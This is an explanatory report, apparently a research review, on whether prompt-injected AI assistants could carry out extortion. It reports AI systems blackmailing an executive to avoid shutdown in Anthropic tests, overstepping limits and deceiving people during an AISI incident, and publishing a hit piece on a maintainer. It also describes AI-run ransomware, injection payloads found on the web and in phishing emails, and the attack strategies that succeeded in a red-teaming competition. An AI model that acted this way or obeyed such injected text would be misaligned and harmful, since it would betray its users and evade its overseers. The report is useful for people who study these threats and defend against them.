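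A hijacker would find this harder because the same cover story would arrive in a message with no authority, and the hijacker could not easily correct the agent when it went wrong. Putting the story in the agent's instruction file would help, but Gadgil and colleagues had difficulty getting coding agents to overwrite such files.

However, the hijacker may not need the assistant's judgement. Anyone who can extract a large part of a mailbox can search it afterwards with their own model, which will follow their instructions without being tricked.

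### Whether the assistant would write the threat

The best-known evidence on this step comes from tests that Anthropic published in June 2025. They looked for agentic misalignment, Anthropic's term for an agent acting against the people it works for to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes how researchers gave a model a role in a fictional company and access to the company's email. In the blackmail scenario, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the emails showed that the company planned to shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. The model threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown.

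Nobody had told the model to threaten anyone, and there was no attacker. Anthropic found similar behaviour in 16 major models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In other scenarios, models could leak company secrets or let an executive die by not reporting an emergency, although Anthropic called the second scenario highly improbable.

The researchers made the first three steps easy. They put the secret in the inbox, and it pointed to one obvious target who had the power to grant the demand. A real mailbox would contain years of dull correspondence, and the damaging detail might be a single line. The tests are good evidence that models could write a blackmail message and would sometimes choose to, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would find its own material.

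Later work by Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. An experimental model in the same study committed blackmail in 65% of runs. That rate fell to 19% after further training on stories and documents about how an AI should behave.

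Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools. When a model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which included a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

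This detail could matter for injection because some payloads try to give the model a new role, and a model that behaves worse under another name might also behave worse in a role an attacker assigns. The study contained no injected text, so this is a guess.

The explanation also suggested a remedy. Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text from the temptation examples.

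Newer models do far better on the original scenarios. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models have not blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests since Claude Haiku 4.5. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models from several companies on the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios. The models clearly refused to steal the company's files, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal.

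These results are encouraging, but the scenarios have been public since 2025, and a model may have learned how to behave in them without learning to behave well elsewhere. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less widely known scenarios.

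Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in new scenarios, none of which involved blackmail. In one scenario, an agent worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when Marcus asked it to. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

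In another run, GPT-5.5 acted against Marcus. It sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. After he told it to stop, it warned the investors not to rely on the notice.

Both runs are relevant to what a hijacked assistant might do. In the first, the model complied with a series of small requests that together concealed a fraud. In the second, it used its owner's private files against him because it concluded he was doing wrong. It made no demand, and many people would approve of the warning. But an attacker might exploit the same tendency by sending the agent false evidence of wrongdoing. Lynch and colleagues did not test that, and because they were searching for failures, their results do not show how common such behaviour is.

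A model's refusal to blackmail someone in a staged test is also weaker protection than it seems. An attacker can write the threat in advance and have the assistant repeat it, as Nassi and colleagues did when they had Google Assistant read out abuse they had written. The assistant would then only have to add a detail or two from the user's mail. An attacker can also split the work into requests that each look innocent, a method already used in an experimental piece of ransomware.

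### Locking files and collecting the ransom

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, researchers at New York University's engineering school had built it as an experiment to test whether a language model could run a complete attack. ESET (2025) then updated its announcement to say that PromptLock appeared to be a proof of concept and not malware in active use.

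Ordinary ransomware contains finished malicious code. The prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) instead contains instructions in plain English, which it sends to a language model that writes the code during the attack. The code differs each time, so it is harder for antivirus software to recognise.

The attack has four phases. The model first surveys the computer, then picks out the sensitive files. Next it chooses what to do with them, which might mean copying them from a personal computer, encrypting them on a company server, or destroying them on an industrial controller. Finally it writes a ransom note that mentions the victim's files. If a piece of code fails, the model receives an explanation of the error and tries again.

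Raz and colleagues used open-weight models without a special jailbreak. They worded each task to resemble a legitimate request and never gave the model the whole plan. The models still refused some requests to extract or destroy data. The researchers also gave the prototype an advantage by assuming that it was already running on the victim's machine. They did not model negotiation or payment.

By July 2026, a similar attack had reached a real target. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig called the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent. The title is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which had a known flaw that let anyone run code on the server without logging in. From there it attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals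 and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact.

The code contained comments explaining the reason for each action, which people rarely write in code they will use only once. The agent also recovered from mistakes quickly. When a login failed, it found the likely cause and issued a working correction 31 seconds later. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code.

It is less clear how much a person had decided beforehand, because Clark could not see the operator's instructions to the agent. Clark also does not know where the agent got the administrator's password for the database server. The route in was an ordinary software flaw, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had injected instructions into an assistant.

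In the last step, the agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. A victim might still have paid, since they would have had no way to know this.

Accounts differ on whether the operator could have received the money. Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There* concludes that the operation could not have produced a payout, because the agent used an example Bitcoin address from public documentation as a placeholder. Clark agrees that the address appears in documentation, but adds that it belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. The agent may have reproduced the address from its training text, or the operator may control the wallet. Clark's caution is reasonable, since a well-known example address can still have an owner.

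ZeroFox (2026), another security company, expects code written by autonomous agents to be unreliable for now and likely to result in broken extortion demands. But at least one of the faults was easy to correct. By 20 July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) was describing a second attack on the same Langflow server, which used a purpose-built ransomware program and the same contact address. The program encrypted each run's key with a built-in public key, so whoever held the matching private key could unlock the files after payment.

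It searched for about 180 file types, including trained AI models, which can cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. The new note contained no Bitcoin address. Victims had seven days to write for payment instructions, so someone would have had to reply. Clark saw no sign of stolen data in this second attack, and the operator's only leverage was the locked files.

A hijacked coding agent with permission to run commands would have much of the access that JADEPUFFER's agent had after breaking in. But it would have to keep working for the attacker through a long series of steps, any of which might prompt a refusal or catch the user's attention. An attacker would do better to have it download and run a finished ransomware program, which would do the rest without the agent. Rehberger got an Anthropic agent to install remote-control malware in much the same way. Getting an agent to delete files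 is simpler still, and attackers have planted payloads that attempt it, but deletion leaves the attacker with no files to ransom.

### Agents that put pressure on real people

In the fifth step, the agent must pressure a real person. Two cases from 2026 come close to this, although neither involved a hijacked assistant.

The first concerned matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that in February an agent using the account name crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

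In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers two explanations for the agent's post. A person may have told the agent to write it or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent may have acted by itself, guided by its "soul" document, a file describing its personality that both its owner and the agent could edit. Neither explanation involves an outsider's text, so Shambaugh's account does not support the claim in some machine-written posts online that this was blackmail driven by prompt injection.

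The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, Shambaugh reports, described the agent as a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised but denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. These claims are hard to check because the operator is anonymous, but no evidence has emerged that a third party hijacked the agent.

The case was not blackmail either, because the agent had no secret to reveal and published its attack without first making a threat. Shambaugh describes an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, while Lynch and colleagues call it an attempt to coerce him. "Coercion" fits only if the post carried an implied threat of further attacks. Despite the pressure, the maintainers never accepted the code.

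The post still did some damage. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly from people who had read its post but not the full discussion. An extortionist could exploit this by threatening to publish a convincing false accusation, which would not require stealing any secrets.

The second case happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber security challenge that seven models attempted 122 times in all. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

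In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Nobody had hijacked this agent or told it to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it was trying to complete its task and that deception was one of the methods it found. The agent also attempted prompt injection itself, trying to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them.

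The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior. AISI is unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

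Neither the fake identities nor the blog post involved an explicit threat, so both cases are evidence of social pressure rather than extortion. Both agents also approached their targets as strangers on a public website, without the trust or private knowledge that a person's own assistant would have.

The table compares the best evidence for each step. I​t includes the locking of files as an alternative to finding secrets.

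| Step | Best evidence | Who directed the AI | Was injection involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find damaging material | EchoLeak and the Copilot Personal flaw | Researchers acting as attackers | Yes |
| Or lock the files | JADEPUFFER | An unknown operator | No |
| Judge its value | The Claude Code extortion | A criminal, as the user | No |
| Choose whom to threaten | The Claude Code extortion | A criminal, as the user | No |
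| Write the threat | The Claude Code extortion and Anthropic's blackmail tests | A criminal in one, nobody in the other | No |
| Deliver it | Ransom notes on victims' screens in the Claude Code extortion | A criminal, as the user | No |
| Deliver abuse without a demand | The calendar attack on Google Assistant | Researchers acting as attackers | Yes |
| Collect payment | No confirmed case | | |

Anthropic does not report whether any of the 17 organisations paid.

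### Why not send the threat by ordinary email?

A thief who already has the compromising material can send the threat from an anonymous email account, as the Vastaamo hacker did. The thief then controls the wording and timing, can answer the victim's questions, and avoids the risk that a model will refuse or garble the message. Sending the threat through the victim's assistant would also reveal how the thief got in, and the victim could then disconnect the assistant. On this view, attackers would use prompt injection to steal the data and then carry out the extortion themselves.

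An attacker who controls a capable agent may also not need to threaten anyone. If the agent can make payments or reset passwords, the attacker can try to have it send money or try to take over accounts. Extortion is useful mainly for getting things the agent cannot provide, such as a large bank transfer that needs the director's approval or a decision that only the director can make.

One reply to the email objection is that automation would let criminals threaten many more people. Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands, where before they might have ruined a few lives at a time. Raz and colleagues similarly expect gangs to attack victims who were once not worth the effort. This is plausible, but it mostly applies to the criminal's own agents. Someone with a thousand stolen mailboxes can have their own model read them all and write a thousand emails.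 Using the victims' assistants instead would save the attacker some computing costs, but those assistants would be much less likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

Personalisation is another possible advantage. The ransom notes in the Claude Code case gave victims' exact financial figures and employee numbers, and threatened them with their industry's regulations. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. But Claude Code wrote those notes from data the criminal had already stolen. A hijacked assistant would add something only if it could keep reporting on the victim after the threat arrived, for example that they had written to a lawyer or asked the bank about a loan. That would take the kind of persistence and remote steering that Rehberger demonstrated.

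People's trust in their own assistant helps an attacker deceive them, but it probably does little for an open threat, since a blackmailer does not need to be liked. A hijacked assistant might be more useful as a false adviser. Suppose the attacker sends the director a blackmail demand by ordinary email, and the director asks the assistant whether it is genuine. To weaken the director's resistance, the assistant could answer that the threat looks credible and that most people in this position pay. It could also hide a warning from the bank. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, though emailed threats and false advice are each familiar on their own.

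An attacker has the most reason to deliver a threat through the assistant when they can't get the data out. Adversa AI's data theft failed on Gemini because code running there could not contact outside websites. An attacker in that position has no secret to cite in a threatening email. But the assistant can see the secret and is already talking to the victim, so it could quote the secret and demand payment to an address in the payload without sending any data out of the account.

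An attacker who threatened to reveal a secret they had never seen would be bluffing, but the victim might not realise that. If the assistant could send mail, the threat could be real. A developer might block messages to unknown addresses but still allow them to the user's spouse or colleagues, the people a blackmailer would threaten to tell. Blocking the routes to an attacker's server would therefore stop theft but might not stop blackmail. This remains hypothetical, and it would work only if the model wrote or repeated the threat.

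For most blackmail, the objection that a criminal could just send an ordinary email seems right. A criminal who can steal the data has little reason to leave the rest of the job to an assistant that might refuse. The exceptions are attacks in which the criminal cannot get the data out, and attacks in which the assistant misleads someone who is already under threat from another source.

### Whether anyone would notice

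If criminals use assistants only to steal private information, the victim sees an ordinary blackmail email. The victim might suspect a stolen password or a former partner before suspecting a calendar invitation that an assistant read weeks earlier. The police would record the case as blackmail, if they heard about it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used an assistant this way.

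The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence about threats that an assistant delivers itself. Such a threat would appear on the user's screen, where they could photograph it, and newspapers would be interested in the story. Some victims would stay silent to protect their secret, and others might mistake the message for a malfunction. But if attackers were sending such threats to large numbers of people, someone would probably have made one public.

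Even a well-recorded attack can leave its origin unclear. Sysdig captured hundreds of pieces of JADEPUFFER's code but could not tell how the agent had obtained the database password. The matplotlib dispute took place entirely in public, yet Shambaugh could not tell whether a person had ordered the post.

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice them until 28 July, even though AISI was running the agents itself. The team noticed because the agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system monitoring the test as it ran. Most people who use an assistant have no security team to notice unusual traffic.

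The company that provides the model may be better able to detect and trace extortion. Anthropic identified the Claude Code extortion, closed the accounts involved and began developing a classifier to detect similar activity. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids this scrutiny, which is another reason to analyze the data and write the threats there. If the data came from a hijacked assistant, the assistant's provider may still have a record of what the assistant read before it sent the data out. That record could connect a blackmail email to an earlier injection, but only if someone looks for it before it is deleted.

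## What attackers have been caught planting

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. To find out what other people attempt, researchers have searched web pages and emails for injected instructions. Finding such instructions proves that someone planted them, but not that an assistant read or followed them. Some would be harmless even if followed, such as a request for a poem about corn.

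### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed count. The researchers used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers and devices, because they can find machines that no web page links to.

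They searched for 3,963 phrases, including many variations on an order to ignore previous instructions, and got 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, including more than half of those from Common Crawl. A tutorial about prompt injection, for example, contains the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, inspected them in context and settled the doubtful ones together. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

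Only the Common Crawl results can show how common injections are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan only for matching pages. The archive had 9,676 affected pages in 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, since an operator can put the same payload on every page of a site. One request for a story, for example, appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Popular sites had lower rates, so assistants may encounter injections less often than the page count suggests.

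The number of planted payloads is probably higher, because a keyword search misses any that avoid the listed phrases. A payload can give the model false context, for example, without telling it to ignore anything. The search could also miss disguised text and text in other languages, and it did not cover images. A site could show its payload only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. Common Crawl also contains little from social media or pages behind logins. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and nobody knows how far it is below the true number.

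The method may also make attackers look cruder than they are. In 99% of the injections, the attacker told the model to abandon its task, but that figure is high partly because the researchers had searched for such orders.

Site operators introduced 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supplied to a site, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

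### What the planted text asked for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with its apparent purpose. An injection could have several labels, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Typical request | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | Output random numbers or endless nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data | Do not reuse personal details or train on this text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
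| Detecting AI visitors | Include a certain word in a form, which gives a bot away | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | Praise a product or treat this page as the authority | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | Reveal the developer's instructions or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a conflict between website owners and the automated programs that copy their pages. Of the disruptive injections, 8,469 were meant to spoil the AI's output. Another 157 contained commands, such as deleting a database, that could do serious damage if an agent with enough access ran them. Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted the developer's instructions, and four targeted other secrets. Judging by these labels, at most those four could have yielded material for blackmail.

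None of the categories was extortion. The researchers drew their categories from the payloads themselves, so extortion would probably have had its own category if it had been common. This is fairly good evidence that people were not planting extortion payloads widely on the public web in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether attackers were trying to blackmail specific people, because they would more likely do that through an email or a calendar invitation, which Common Crawl doesn't contain.

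About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends with a page but the browser does not display. An assistant that receives only the text of a page would not receive those injections. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

### Whether models followed the planted text

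Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 results by hand and found that the models had followed the injection 81 times, or 1.6% of the time.

| Format of the page | Injection followed | No usable output |
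|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all page code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that its author hid a passage, so the passage looks like ordinary content. The low rates for the longer formats are less reassuring than they look, because some models ran out of context before producing a summary.

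The two closed-source models followed injections in 0.6% of attempts and pointed out the attack in 25.1%. In six cases, a model recognised the injection but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates describe mostly crude payloads, and each distinct payload counted equally regardless of how many pages it appeared on. Laboratory attackers who revise their text against a particular model succeed far more often. The models in this test also had no tools, so the worst they could do was produce a bad summary, and the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have deleted a file or made a payment.

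### What three security teams found

In April 2026, Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, which collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google's researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading.

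Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. Some sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

Google reported that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how many there were, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The figure counts only planted payloads, so it could rise even if no more assistants obeyed them. A three-month comparison also cannot show whether the increase will last.

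Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more aggressive payloads in March 2026. The strongest evidence of criminal intent came from a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. Some were invisible or encoded, and one repeated the command in several languages. Any victims would have been shoppers who saw the approved advert. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind but knows of no confirmed success against a live advert checker.

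Unit 42 also describes twelve other cases. Four of them tried to get an agent to spend money:

- signing the user up for a paid subscription
- making a donation
- buying running shoes
- sending $5,000 through PayPal

The shoe page's hidden text also included a warning that the agent would fail a test unless it acted immediately. The other cases included commands to delete a database, a request for only positive reviews of a spa, and an order to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

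In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of payloads were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. Unit 42 does not give the total number of payloads, so readers cannot convert these percentages into counts. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent that reads the page has access to a database.

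The security company Forcepoint reported on its own search in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes payloads from ten live sites. One gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. It was on the same site as Unit 42's $5,000 case, so the two reports seem to describe a single attempt. Sewani argues that such exact instructions show an attack ready for immediate use. That may be right, but Unit 42 lists the payment account as "shiftypumpkin", which could also belong to a prankster.

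Some of the other nine look less like crimes on closer reading. One contained a request for a secret API key, a password that lets one program use another, and an instruction not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the hidden text contestants look for in hacking competitions, so the prompt may have come from a contest. Another contained instructions to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". A donation request that routed payments through a real payment service is harder to explain as a joke.

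Sewani concludes that all ten cases follow the same sequence, ending in a real-world action. But the evidence for each case is text on a web page, and none of the descriptions shows an assistant obeying that text.

Sewani also thinks the similar wording on different sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found, but say their data do not show coordination. People may be copying jokes and anti-scraping tips from one another. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

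Attackers have kept trying to get payments out of agents. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). An attacker who can get money this way doesn't need to threaten users, which may be one reason these findings include no such threats.

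### Phishing emails that also target the assistant

Evidence from real mailboxes is more relevant to blackmail than web scans are, but it is harder to get because researchers can't search private mail the way they can search Common Crawl. The evidence comes mainly from companies that filter email for their customers.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails in July 2025. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes another early case, a phishing campaign against Gmail users. The emails contained text that closely resembled instructions to an AI, apparently to confuse the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious messages. The researcher who found the text was not sure the attacker intended this, and thought the text might have been meaningless filler or a false trail.

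Barracuda found a clearer case in October 2026, a phishing campaign in which each email had one trick for the recipient and another for the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The sample it examined looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient. The trick for the recipient was a password-protected attachment with the password in the message, which makes it hard for security software to inspect the file. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen login details.

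The email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the email might then find it recommended in their inbox summary. Figueroa had demonstrated much the same attack on Gemini the year before, using a false warning about a password.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) points out that hidden text can affect an assistant only if the product passes it to the model. Some products may remove it first.

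*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a second campaign, in emails that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity firm. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the target companies and usually wrote to the financial controller. They added a fake chain of earlier replies and a 10% discount that was about to expire.

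The same emails contained instructions for any assistant or agent that might read them. The attackers hid the text by shrinking it to almost nothing, colouring it white, and writing it in invisible Unicode characters. Rehberger had shown that the last method could work on some models.

These emails leave little doubt about criminal intent, unlike many of the web payloads. But both campaigns added an injection to a fraud that could work without one. If a financial controller had paid the $88,000, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant had contributed, because the false invoice and the pressure from a supposed chief executive might have been enough.

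### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. The original research is Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July by a company that sells email security. Its researchers found advertisements on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate four kinds of carrier:

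- **Emails** contain white text on a white background. In one example, the visible message asked for financial data and the hidden text gave further instructions.
- **PDF files** look like ordinary documents. The example was a non-disclosure agreement with a buried instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address.
- **Calendar invitations** present the payload as a meeting agenda. One asked the agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction.
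- **Web pages** include adverts with the payload in an image's text description, where a browser normally doesn't display it. One example sought passwords from files on the user's computer.

The calendar tool closely resembles the attack that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated on Google's assistants. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the target's calendar before the target accepted it. A buyer would not need to know how to write a payload or where to hide it.

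An advertisement doesn't show that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Proofpoint says it's debatable whether an agent would process the text in the PDF example, because of where the tool puts it. A scanning service found nothing malicious in that file, but the instruction was the only harmful thing in it. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, with little exploitation seen in practice. Its researchers suspect criminals have had little reason to change methods, because deceiving people directly still works well.

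The examples are meant to obtain spreadsheets, financial data and passwords. Criminals could use some of this data for extortion, especially against a company, but none of the four tools is advertised as a way to threaten anyone through their assistant.

Criminals also distribute malicious AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that ESET identified thousands of malicious AI toolsets, and tens of thousands of suspicious ones, in the first half of 2026. These figures cover more than prompt injection, since a malicious toolset can contain ordinary malware instead.

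### Confirmed victims

*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), an article by the security company Darktrace, reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. That is far fewer than the thousands of payloads on the web, but the two counts are hard to compare. Anyone with a web archive can find a payload, while confirming a victim requires a record of what an assistant read and did next, which normally only the user or the provider has.

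Google, Unit 42, Sewani, and Khodayari and colleagues do not describe anyone who lost money or data to the payloads they found, though their methods would rarely have revealed such victims. For the $5,000 payload, PayPal's records would show whether any money reached the account, but neither Unit 42 nor Sewani reports asking PayPal.

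## How often attacks succeed against current models

Too few victims have been confirmed to calculate a success rate from real attacks. The available figures come from tests, and they depend as much on the attacker's skill and knowledge, the number of tries and the definition of success as on the model. This is why Khodayari and colleagues could measure a success rate of 1.6% for text found on web pages, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian 96.7% for an adaptive attack.

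### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

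In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In every scenario, the user had asked for something harmless. The participant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent was about to read, such as an email or a code comment.

A successful attack normally had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains the payload. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. Gray Swan added the second requirement because people tend to read only an agent's final answer. Software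 checked the action and a language model judged the reply, although nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The need for concealment lowered these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the concealment conditions in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rates for the action alone are more relevant to an attacker who wants to steal someone's emails and then blackmail them, since that attacker may not mind if the assistant mentions the theft afterwards.

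The published rates are successes divided by all attempts, including those never submitted for judging. Participants could look at the agent's response and submit an attack only if it seemed to have worked. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give a success rate of 12.8%.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a graduate-level science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's general ability.

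### Attacks that worked on several models

Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. For most models, the rate was far higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks on weak models rarely transferred to stronger ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gray Swan suggests that an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow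 instructions. That is plausible, though 44 attacks is a small sample.

A payload that an attacker develops in private on an open-weight model would have a fair chance against other weak models but very little against the strongest commercial ones.

A few templates worked widely with only small changes in wording. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and the models treated the injected text as commands from that panel.

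Gray Swan also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Inserting fake reasoning that looked like the model's own had the highest average success rate, at 4.3%. Promising the model rewards or threatening it with punishment, such as being shut down, came third at 4.0%. Open pressure on a model did slightly better than average here, although *AgentPhishing* found it a little less effective than a request that fits existing work. Attempts combined four strategies on average, so the competition can't show how much any one contributed.

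### Why Gray Swan calls its rates an upper bound

Participants knew far more than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which tool call would count as success. Gray Swan had also asked companies to switch off the filters that some normally run around their models. Gray Swan therefore describes the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, and says they do not measure how often real attacks succeed.

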